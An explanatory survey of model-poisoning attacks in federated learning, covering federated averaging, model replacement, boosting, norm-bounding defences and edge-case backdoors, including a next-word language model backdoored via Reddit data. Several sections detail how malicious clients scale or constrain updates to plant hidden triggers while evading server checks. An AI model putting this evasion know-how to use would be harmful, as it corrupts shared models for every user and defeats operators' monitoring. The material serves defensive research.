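# Model Poisoning by Malicious Clients in Federated Learning

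## How federated learning works and what a malicious client can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines the changes into one shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but private.

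In model poisoning, a malicious client exploits this arrangement by sending the server changes that no honest training would produce, either to ruin the shared model or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. McMahan and colleagues recognised that clients in a deployed system might send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their work. Researchers have since published many attacks and defences.

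### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that a typical application on phones needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

At the start of a round, the server selects some of the N clients. With phones, it can choose only among those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends the selected clients the current global model, a vector of weights wₜ. Each client k then trains that model on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. In federated averaging (FedAvg), a client usually makes several passes over its data before reporting, which takes more computation but less communication, the scarcer resource on a phone. The client ends with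 its own weights vₖ and sends the server its update, Δₖ = vₖ − wₜ.

Some clients drop out along the way, and n updates arrive. The server averages them, giving each client a share in proportion to the number of training examples sₖ that it holds:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ),  where pₖ = sₖ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

η is the server learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the global model along the averaged update. In the original algorithm, the server replaces the global model with the weighted average of the clients' models, which is equivalent to η = 1. Later systems often pass the averaged update to a more elaborate optimiser on the server.

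Suppose a model has two weights, currently (1, 2), and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their shares of the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Local training takes the first client's copy to (1.4, 2), the second's to (1.2, 1.8) and the third's to (0.9, 2.2). The updates are then (0.4, 0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2). The first coordinate of the weighted average is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.04, and the second is 0 − 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.06. With η = 1 the new global model is (1.04, 2.06). With η = 0.5 the server moves the model half as far, to (1.02, 2.03). All three clients are honest, and it is normal for their updates to point in different directions.

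### Phones and organisations

Federated learning takes two main forms, and a malicious client has very different opportunities in each.

In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other consumer devices, numbering from thousands to billions. Avent and colleagues put the number of clients at 50 to 5,000 per round and 100,000 to 10 million over the training of one model, which takes one to ten days. The server cannot request a particular phone, and any given phone will probably take part only once in training a model. The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses models trained this way to predict the next word. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google engineers Daly, Eichner and colleagues reported that they had trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models with federated learning. They also reported that federated systems could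 reliably train only models with millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model has.

In cross-silo learning the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. Their machines are reliable, the server can identify each one, and all of them usually take part in every round, so n = N. The usual example is WeBank, a Chinese online bank that has used federated learning to rate the credit of small businesses. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark study of poisoning attacks and defences, still listed this use among real-world applications in early 2025. This mention by outside researchers is weaker evidence of current use than Google's account of Gboard.

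A single malicious client may be insignificant among millions of phones, as Avent and colleagues point out, but it could have enormous influence among ten banks. How much to worry about the second case is disputed. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo systems, because the participants work under contract and professionals maintain their software. That argument applies better to outsiders who break in than to a participant that signs the contract in bad faith.

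### What the server cannot check

The server receives a list of numbers from each client. To check whether honest training produced it, the server would have to repeat the training on the same examples, which never leave the client. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in ordinary distributed training, where many machines share one job. Either every machine computes on the same sample, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work, or the machines accept results they cannot verify. Federated learning rules out the first option because the clients have no data in common.

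The server also cannot infer much from an update that looks unusual. A teenager's phone and a lawyer's phone hold different kinds of text, so honest training on them yields different updates. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). A defence that discards every unusual update will discard some honest clients' updates along with the attacker's.

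Privacy protections further limit what the server can see. McMahan and colleagues observed that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. For some Gboard models, Google uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. One proposal for checking clients' work directly, from Avent and colleagues, is that a phone's hardware might attest that an update came from a correct computation on images from the phone's own camera. Five years later, Daly and colleagues still listed verifying client-side work among the difficulties of production systems.

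### What a malicious client controls

A client's data is the easiest thing to corrupt. In the simplest attack, label flipping, the attacker changes the correct labels on the training examples. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, for example, a label l becomes 9 − l, so a picture of a handwritten 1 is labelled 8. The client's software then trains on these examples as usual and sends an update that moves the model towards the wrong answers.

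An attacker who controls the client's software can also change the training procedure, by raising the learning rate, adding passes over the data or substituting a different loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Alternatively, the attacker can train honestly and then alter the result. One early attack multiplies the honest update by a negative number, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest training. The attacker can also skip training and send any vector. If the server relies on the client to report its number of examples, sₖ, the attacker can overstate it to give the update more weight in the average.

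The attacker can also vary the client's behavior over time, for example by acting honestly for many rounds and attacking in one. Each time the server selects the client, it sends the latest global model, so the attacker can see how well the last attempt worked and adjust the next. An attacker with several clients can use what it learns from those selected early to adjust the attacks of those selected later. These opportunities depend on the setting. A lone phone may get one chance to attack in all of training, whereas a bank in a cross-silo federation gets one in every round.

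Researchers mainly distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data but leaves the training procedure alone, from model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the procedure or the update. Every data-poisoning attack ends in an altered update, so model poisoning can do anything data poisoning can. The reverse is probably not true. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers and whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data will make honest software report a gradient of 7 for this function, but a model poisoner can report 7 directly. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal proof.

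Data poisoning, the weaker attack, is much easier to mount. An attacker can poison a keyboard's training data just by typing, but to rewrite its updates they must defeat the phone's security and keep up with Google's changes to the training software. An attacker can therefore plausibly corrupt the data of many more clients than they can break into. Many published attacks mix the two methods, for instance by training on doctored examples and then enlarging the resulting update. These count as model poisoning here because the client no longer follows the training procedure.

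### What attackers aim for

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. An extreme attack makes the model useless, which any operator would notice. A milder one may cause more trouble in practice, because an operator who has never seen the model's accuracy without attackers has no reason to think anything is wrong. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that on a standard dataset of handwritten characters, federated learning reaches about 85% accuracy without attackers and between 78% and 82% under untargeted attacks.

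A backdoor attack changes what the model does on inputs the attacker has chosen while preserving its general accuracy. Many papers call this a targeted attack. The attacker might add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them as birds. The finished model then classifies cars correctly except for green cars with the mark. A semantic backdoor needs no mark. The attacker teaches the model that all green cars are birds, so unaltered photographs trigger the error. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wants. This rate can be high even when overall accuracy is excellent, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy will miss the attack.

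The two goals can overlap. Avent and colleagues note that a backdoor tied to a feature that appears in every test image is in effect an untargeted attack. The distinction still matters for judging defences, because a rule that keeps the model accurate may not stop a backdoor.

### What attackers know

Published attacks assume very different amounts of attacker knowledge, so their results are hard to compare without taking this into account. At minimum, the attacker knows its own client's data and, if it controls the client's software, the global model that the server sends. That is enough to reverse the sign of the client's update or submit random noise. An attacker who only poisons the training data does not need to see the model. Using the deployed model does not help an attacker much, since the copy that makes predictions on a phone is separate from the copy in training.

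An attacker may also control several clients and pool their data and updates. If each of these clients first trains as instructed, the attacker can use the results to estimate the average honest update and how much honest updates vary. A stronger assumption is that the attacker sees the update of every honest client in the round. Zhang and colleagues describe this attacker as eavesdropping on the other clients, which is difficult when the clients are strangers' phones and the messages are encrypted. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider access to all clients' data impractical in production and leave it out of their experiments.

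The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine n updates into one. Several strong attacks use the rule to work out how far an update can deviate before the server rejects it.

Generous assumptions about what an attacker knows are useful for testing defences, because a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less. But they are a poor guide to the danger a particular system faces. An attack that works only if the attacker knows every honest client's update reveals a weakness in the aggregation rule, but is little evidence that anyone could exploit it.

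### One client against the average

Researchers call a client that may send anything a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing. In the late 1970s Robert Shostak, working on a NASA-sponsored project at the research institute SRI International, studied how computers can reach agreement when some of them are faulty and send different information to different machines. His colleague Leslie Lamport recast the problem as a story about generals besieging a city, who must agree by messenger whether to attack even though some of them are traitors. The generals were originally Albanian but became Byzantine to avoid giving offence.

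In federated learning, one server normally sends every selected client the same model, so the Byzantine generals' problem of reaching agreement hardly arises. The assumption that a faulty participant may do anything still carries over, and it covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard et al.'s conference paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biased local data as causes alongside attackers.

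Their starting point is that the plain average cannot survive even one such client. Let the server give all n clients equal shares, and let U be any vector at all. If client n knows the other updates, it sends the vector in the first line below, and the server's average comes out as in the second:

Δₙ = nU − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁)

(1/n)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁ + Δₙ) = (1/n)(nU) = U

The honest updates cancel, so the attacker chooses the result. This also works when clients have unequal shares. In the example with three clients, suppose the first, whose share is only 0.1, wants to reset the global model from (1, 2) to (0, 0). With η = 1, the weighted average of the updates must equal (−1, −2). The other two clients contribute (0, 0.06) to that average, so the first must send (−10, −20.6).

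An attacker can bring the average close to a target U without knowing the other clients' updates exactly. If the attacker has only an estimate of their sum, the average differs from U by the error in that estimate divided by n, the number of updates averaged. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model needs no estimate, because submitting a large enough vector will do it.

The malicious update in the example is about eighty times as long as the longer of the two honest ones, so a server that inspected individual updates would almost certainly notice it, but averaging does not include such a check. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same result for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the products. A server could block the attack by setting the malicious client's number to zero, but it would need to know which client is malicious. A rule that withstands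 even one Byzantine client therefore has to be non-linear, so the server must cap, discard or reweight updates according to what they contain.

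## Scaling an update so that it replaces the averaged model

A client that can push the average to any vector must still choose a target. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) chose a complete, accurate model with a backdoor. They showed that one client could make the server adopt this model in a single round, without knowing what the other clients had sent. They called the method model replacement.

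### Why ordinary backdoor training fails

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the obvious way, by training on a mix of doctored and correct examples so that its copy of the model learns both the backdoor and the normal task. It then sends its update as usual. The backdoor works well in the attacker's copy, but the server combines that copy with those of clients that have no doctored examples.

Suppose one weight of the global model is 2 and the backdoor needs it to be 3. The client sends an update of 1. If the server adds only a hundredth of each update to the global model, the weight becomes 2.01 and the backdoor has almost no effect.

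Later rounds then undo even this small gain, because honest clients unintentionally shift the same weights as they train. Neural networks generally lose an earlier skill when they train on something else, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. An attacker who relies on ordinary training therefore needs the server to select the malicious clients repeatedly, and makes slow progress even then.

### Deriving the scale factor

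Model replacement overcomes the dilution by enlarging the update in advance. The server in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments gives every update the same weight, but it divides their sum by N, the number of clients in the whole system, where the usual average divides by n, the number of updates in the round:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η′/N)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Here η′ = ηN/n is the server learning rate on their scale, where η is the server learning rate in the ordinary formula for federated averaging, so the two formulas are equivalent.

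Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants, and let client n be malicious. Setting wₜ₊₁ equal to X and solving for the malicious update gives

Δₙ = (N/η′)(X − wₜ) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ₋₁) ≈ (N/η′)(X − wₜ)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the bracket, so it leaves them out. This makes little difference once the global model is close to convergence, because the honest updates then reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel one another. The attacker only has to train X and multiply the difference between X and the global model by the scale factor γ = N/η′, which equals n/η.

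In the example, γ is 100. The attacker wants to move the weight from 2 to 3, so it multiplies the difference of 1 by γ and sends an update of 100, equivalent to submitting a model whose weight is 102. The server computes 2 + 100/100 = 3. If the honest updates add up to 0.5 instead of zero, the new weight is 3.005, and the backdoor still works.

An attacker that does not know N or η′ can raise the factor each time the server selects it and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model. The factor does not need to be exact. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction tests, factors well below the exact value still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above it did not break the model. If the server selects several malicious clients in one round, they divide the enlarged update among themselves, because two full replacements at once would move the weight in the example to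 4.

### Making the update look ordinary

Any server that inspects updates individually would easily notice one that is a hundred times its natural length. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues also designed two ways to evade detection when the server can inspect individual updates.

The first, constrain-and-scale, builds evasion into the attacker's training. The attacker minimises the loss

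L = αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano

L_class measures the model's errors on a mixture of ordinary and doctored examples, so reducing it improves both the normal task and the backdoor. L_ano measures how abnormal the model is by the server's detection criteria, for example by its distance from the global model. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. After training, the attacker scales the update as before. Including L_ano helps because scaling multiplies the model's distance from the global model, so halving that distance during training also halves the length of the enlarged update. The method assumes that the attacker knows what the detector measures.

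Train-and-scale is simpler and suits a detector that looks only at the length of updates. The attacker trains without a penalty and then chooses the largest scale factor that the detector will accept:

γ = S / ‖X − wₜ‖

S is the longest update that passes, and ‖X − wₜ‖ is the distance between the backdoored model and the global one. If S is 20 and the distance is 0.5, the scaling factor γ is 40. Where full replacement needs a factor of 100, this moves the global model 40% of the way to X. An attacker who does not know S can have one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it, or can train several models to see how long honest updates usually are. Several malicious clients can also each send an update within the limit, so that their effects add up. When five of the 100 clients in a round were malicious and sent updates of normal length, the attack reached 50% backdoor accuracy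 in word prediction.

Train-and-scale did better against checks on length, because unrestricted training already enlarges the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale did better against a detector that compared each submitted model's direction with the global model's.

A server might also test the accuracy of each submitted model, because heavy scaling can reduce it. In the image experiments, this check would have flagged many honest clients. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model that was no better than guessing, although the global model was 91% accurate. Each client's photographs were so unevenly spread across the classes that its local model could be inaccurate on its own and still contribute to the average.

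### The experiments on images and text

For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, and the server selected ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a chosen feature as birds. The feature was green paint, racing stripes, or a vertically striped wall in the background. Only the attacker had training pictures with the feature, between 9 and 27 of them depending on the backdoor. The researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three such pictures held out from training, so the scores come from very few original photographs.

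In the text experiment, each of 83,293 Reddit users was a client, and 100 clients took part in each round. The model predicted the next word of a post, and the attacker wanted it to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker replaced the ends of ordinary training sequences with this sentence and computed the loss only on the last word, which left the model's other behaviour almost unchanged.

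The server learning rates, η′, were 1 for images and 800 for text. Both give a scale factor of about 100, but for different reasons. In the text experiment, the server averaged about 100 clients' models and moved the global model almost all the way to that average. In the image experiment, it averaged only ten models and moved the global model a tenth of the way. If it had moved the global model all the way, a factor of 10 would have been enough.

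In the single-shot test, one malicious client took part in one round. Backdoor accuracy rose immediately to almost 100% in both tasks, then declined gradually over the following rounds. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning by one client in one round did not introduce the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues then gave the attacker a fixed share of all clients and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. In image classification, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, model replacement with 0.01% of clients, or eight users, gave a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients, about 2,000 users, for a similar effect according to the paper's results, but its introduction gives 400 users. Even 400 is 50 times as many as model replacement needed.

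The result for eight users depends on whether any of them happens to be selected. With 100 of 83,293 clients chosen per round, the chance that at least one of the eight takes part in 100 rounds is only about 60%. The 50% mean therefore probably averages runs in which the attack never started and runs in which one submission remained effective for a long time.

Some backdoors require a larger update or more data than others. Ten word-prediction backdoors inserted at once each reached at least 90% accuracy, but they needed a larger update. A pixel-pattern backdoor, which had to work on any picture and not just on certain cars, required 20,000 correctly labelled images. That is two-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set, far more than one client would normally hold. With less data, the attacker's model classified most pictures as birds.

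### Why late attacks and rare triggers last longer

The timing of the attack strongly affects how long the backdoor survives. Early in training, honest clients' updates are large and point in similar directions because they all teach the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words and basic shapes. Together, these updates overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. Later in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those inserted after about round 1,000 tended to last. An operator who keeps updating a finished model therefore keeps giving attackers opportunities at the stage when backdoors tend to last.

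Backdoors with rare triggers last longer because honest training seldom changes the weights involved. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights are word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. Backdoors with a common trigger phrase or an infrequent word as the ending faded sooner, though even a poor one lasted more than 20 rounds.

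The choice of trigger also affects how conspicuous the attack is. Teaching the model to continue with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3 when the trigger ended in "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, but only 26.7 when it ended in "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times.

The accuracy of image backdoors dropped after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which leads to a backdoored model very close to the global one, but most models around it lack the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps and leave this small region, and further training often leads back to a model with the backdoor. A higher learning rate for the attacker avoids the dip but makes the update more unusual.

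Published backdoor lifespans also depend partly on the server's and honest clients' settings, which an operator could choose differently. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that a high server learning rate makes a backdoor take hold faster but also fade faster once the attack stops. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to how the global model is expected to change. In A3FL's original experiments, the honest clients' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept that rate constant, the number of rounds for which the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy fell by up to 79%, though accuracy on the main task also fell, by up to 9.7%. With more careful tuning, they cut the backdoor's lifespan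 by 98.6% and lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on the main task.

### Boosting only the malicious part

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) developed a related attack for a client that can take part repeatedly. In the main experiments, ten clients, one of them malicious, took part in every round. They trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the attacker wanted the model to label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker.

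The attacker trains a copy of the global model on that one example with the wrong label and multiplies the update by 10, the inverse of its share in the average. Bhagoji and colleagues call this explicit boosting. After three rounds, the global model labelled the sandal a sneaker with high confidence, while still learning to classify other clothing well. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to the client's training data, without boosting, did not have this effect.

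Boosting alone was easy to detect. Bhagoji and colleagues considered a server that tests each client's model on held-out data and compares the distances between updates. The malicious model's accuracy was never within 10% of the global model's. They therefore added two terms to the attacker's loss, one for the malicious model's error on ordinary data and one for the distance between its update and the other clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker can calculate that average from the change in the global model and its own contribution. It boosts only the part of the loss that concerns the sandal. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

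To pass in almost every round, they separated the two aims in a procedure called alternating minimisation. In each pass of local training, the attacker

1. trains briefly on the mislabelled example;
2. boosts the resulting change and adds it to its copy of the model;
3. trains for longer on ordinary data, with the distance penalty, until the model again looks like an honest one.

The Fashion-MNIST experiment used ten steps of the third kind for each step of the first. The malicious client's distances from the others then overlapped with the distances among honest clients. However, the attack started more slowly. In the second round, the global model gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.17, compared with 0.63 for plain boosting. When the malicious client assumed that the other clients would repeat their previous updates and trained to compensate, these probabilities rose to 0.47 and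 0.82.

Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answered that boosting makes the model forget the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to be present in every round. Each group's own results partly support the other's criticism. Backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted early in training faded quickly. When Bhagoji and colleagues moved to 100 clients with ten per round, the backdoor was missing after some rounds with only honest clients. Replacement therefore better suits attacks on cross-device learning, while repeated boosting better suits attacks on cross-silo learning.

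### Comparisons since 2025

Replacement remains very effective against plain averaging. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, malicious clients that each took part in only one round and scaled their updates reached a success rate of 99.4% under FedAvg, but 0.0% when the server capped the length of updates. In tests on Reddit posts and on tweets, the success rate of replacement stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. However, the attacker in those text experiments controlled 10% of all clients, a thousand times the share with which Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% on Reddit.

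Replacement no longer outperforms data poisoning across a range of defences. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over all the aggregation rules, was 57.3% for replacement, 5.1% for alternating minimisation and 74.2% for simple data poisoning with a visible trigger. On handwritten digits, the model's general accuracy averaged 69.9% under replacement and 94.2% under data poisoning, so an operator would be more likely to notice a replacement attack.

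Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since replacement and alternating minimisation have many settings that need adjusting for each dataset and algorithm, while the simple attack has few. Their set-up probably also favoured data poisoning. Every client took part in every round, so a malicious one could keep renewing its backdoor, whereas replacement was designed for an attacker whom the server rarely selects.

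## Limits on update size, and backdoors that fit within them

Model replacement works because the average accepts an update a hundred times the usual length. The most direct defence is to limit length. In norm-bounding, the server sets a limit S and shortens any update whose norm (its length as a vector) exceeds S, without changing the update's direction:

Δₖ′ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖/S)

If an update is shorter than S, the divisor is 1 and the update stays the same. If it is ten times as long as S, the server divides it by ten. The server then averages the updates as usual.

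In the earlier example, a single weight stands at 2, the backdoor needs it at 3, and the server adds a hundredth of each update. The attacker sends 100. With S = 2, the server cuts this to 2, and the weight moves to 2.02. Without scaling, the attacker would have sent 1 and moved the weight to 2.01. The attacker can still scale its update up to the limit, but here that only doubles the update, and model replacement needs a factor of 100.

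If all clients have equal shares, f malicious clients can move the global model by at most ηfS/n in one round, whatever they send or know. This bound fails if a client can enlarge its share by overstating its number of examples. It also limits only the distance moved in each round, so it does not rule out a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model or one built up over many rounds. The server cannot make S very small, because that would shorten honest updates and slow training. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates, so clients have to shorten their own and prove cryptographically that they did.

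### Testing the limit on handwritten digits

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested norm-bounding on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Each of 3,383 writers was a client with about 100 digits, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

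Even without a defence, the attacker needed to control many clients. A backdoor covering about 300 images from 30 writers became less effective once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. On average, one malicious client took part in each round when 3.3% of clients (about 110) were malicious, and one every ten rounds when 0.33% (about 11) were. Backdoors that covered more writers were harder to plant.

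Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the size limit S and never exceeds it. The attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled digits, and whenever its model drifts further than S/γ from the global model, it pulls the model back to that distance. After repeating this several times, it multiplies the update by the scale factor γ, about 30 in this experiment, so the result is never longer than S. With a limit of 3, the attacker's model has to learn the backdoor while staying within 0.1 of the global model.

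With one malicious client in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary digits. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so this limit left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but the attack weakened when the server also added a little random noise to every weight.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one client by shortening updates and adding random noise. Real privacy guarantees usually need a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues added much less, only enough to disturb the backdoor, and called the defence weak differential privacy. The amount they added is unclear because they give 0.025 as the variance in one place and as the standard deviation in another, a sixfold difference in the size of the noise.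 They offered no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

They also warned that their attack might not be the strongest possible. An attacker might directly design the most damaging update within the limit, or plan over several rounds.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied that the choice of inputs matters as much as the length of the update. They targeted edge cases, which are natural but rare inputs. A set of examples is a p-edge-case set if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p in the data, for some small p > 0. The attacker may give these inputs any labels. Wang and colleagues excluded p = 0 because inputs that could never occur are relatively easy to detect.

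To judge whether a candidate is rare, the attacker can run ordinary examples through a trained network, record the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and fit a probability distribution to them, with one bell-shaped cluster per class. The attacker then measures how probable each candidate is under this distribution.

Like backdoors with rare trigger phrases, these backdoors tend to go uncorrected because honest clients rarely have examples of the inputs they affect. If no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane, calling such a plane a truck causes no error on their training data, and their updates disturb the backdoor only by accident. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. In all five of their tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, but it remained fairly strong when they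 held half.

| Data | Clients | Clients per round | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume given a random wrong label |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative |
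| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 in the main text, 10 in the appendix | Sentences about Athens completed with a negative word |

The attacker needed few images. For the planes, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs, used 196 for training and 49 for testing, and added rotated copies. For the digits, the attacker mixed 66 of the old 7s with 100 ordinary digits.

They compared three attacks. In the first, the client trains as instructed on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. The second uses projected gradient descent, which keeps the model within a chosen distance δ of the global model:

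1. The attacker trains for a few steps on the mixture.
2. It measures the distance between its model and the global model.
3. If the distance exceeds δ, it moves its model straight back towards the global model until the distance equals δ, and continues training.

For example, if δ is 2 and the model has moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5, the attacker shortens the move to (1.2, 1.6). Training continues from there, so the attacker searches for a backdoor that works within the limit. If the server instead shortens a finished update, it may destroy the backdoor. Projecting once every ten steps worked better than after every step.

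The third attack combines projected gradient descent with model replacement. The attacker uses a much smaller δ, then scales the update up to the server's limit. On CIFAR-10, where that limit was 2, δ was 2 without scaling and 0.1 with it. Both versions stay within the limit, so scaling does not allow a longer update. Its advantage, as in model replacement generally, is that the average is close to the model the attacker trained.

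Wang and colleagues tested both projected attacks on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and the tweets, with norm limits of 2, 2 and 1.5. With one attack every ten rounds, both got past norm-bounding, weak noise and several rules that discard or downweight unusual updates. Wang and colleagues tuned δ to the defence, so the result applies to an attacker who knows roughly what the server checks. Data poisoning alone also got past norm-bounding, though more slowly, by adding a little of the backdoor each time. Across their tasks, they reported success with 0.5–1% of clients malicious. When malicious clients took part less often, the attack was slower but still worked if training ran long enough.

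These results are compatible with the experiment on EMNIST writers. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold the same inputs with correct labels, while in Wang and colleagues' main attacks only the attacker held the edge cases. Wang and colleagues also started from partly trained models, such as a CIFAR-10 network at 77.68% accuracy, and such models suit model replacement.

In a further test, more noise stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 overall and on aeroplanes in particular. Accuracy fell most on correctly labelled Southwest planes, the rare inputs that the defence was meant to protect. Halving the width of the network's layers also made the backdoor harder to insert, but smaller networks were less accurate on the main task.

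### Why a small change can be enough

Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that any limit on an update's length could rule out backdoors. Their theorem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly after training so that the model misclassifies them. It shows how to turn such a change to the input into a change to the weights.

Consider one layer of the network, with weight matrix W. When the network processes example j, the layer receives a vector hⱼ. When it processes the adversarially altered version of an edge-case example, the layer receives a slightly different vector h̃ⱼ. The attacker looks for new weights W′ that satisfy

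W′hⱼ = Whⱼ for every ordinary example,

W′hⱼ = Wh̃ⱼ for every edge-case example.

The first condition leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary examples unchanged. Under the second, the model treats each unaltered edge case as the original model treated its altered version, and so gives the attacker's label. These are linear equations, and if the vectors hⱼ are linearly independent, they have a solution with

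‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

Here ε is the largest alteration needed to fool the original model, m is the number of edge-case examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the vectors hⱼ. ρ is close to zero when the vectors are nearly linearly dependent. With ε = 0.5, m = 100 and ρ = 10, a change of length 0.5 is enough to plant the backdoor. The bound on this change is smaller for models that are easier to fool with small changes to their input. Under the theorem's conditions, a model without a backdoor would also have to be free of adversarial examples, which nobody knew how to achieve.

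A companion bound shows why rare inputs help the attacker. The required change to the weights becomes large if an edge case gives the layer almost the same input as an ordinary example with a different label.

The theorem requires the vectors to be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more examples than the layer has inputs. A layer with 512 inputs can meet this condition for at most 512 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The proof also covers only fully connected networks, and it shows that a backdoored model exists nearby without showing that an attacker can steer the server's average to it. The theorem makes it unlikely that norm-bounding can give a general guarantee, but it does not show how well a particular limit will work.

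### Making a small backdoor last

A norm limit forces the attacker to insert a backdoor gradually, so each small gain has to survive the honest updates that follow. Neurotoxin, an attack designed for durability, targets weights that honest clients seldom change. The attacker estimates which weights these are from the latest change in the global model, and avoids the ones that moved most. If four weights last changed by 0.5, 0.01, −0.4 and 0.02, the attacker trains only the second and fourth. Later honest updates are then less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

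Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share one training set. When their data differ, they choose different weights to train, and together they train more of the weights that honest clients use. Chameleon, another durable attack, had the same problem. Dao and colleagues also noted that Neurotoxin's original experiments used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it, so the published results are harder to trust.

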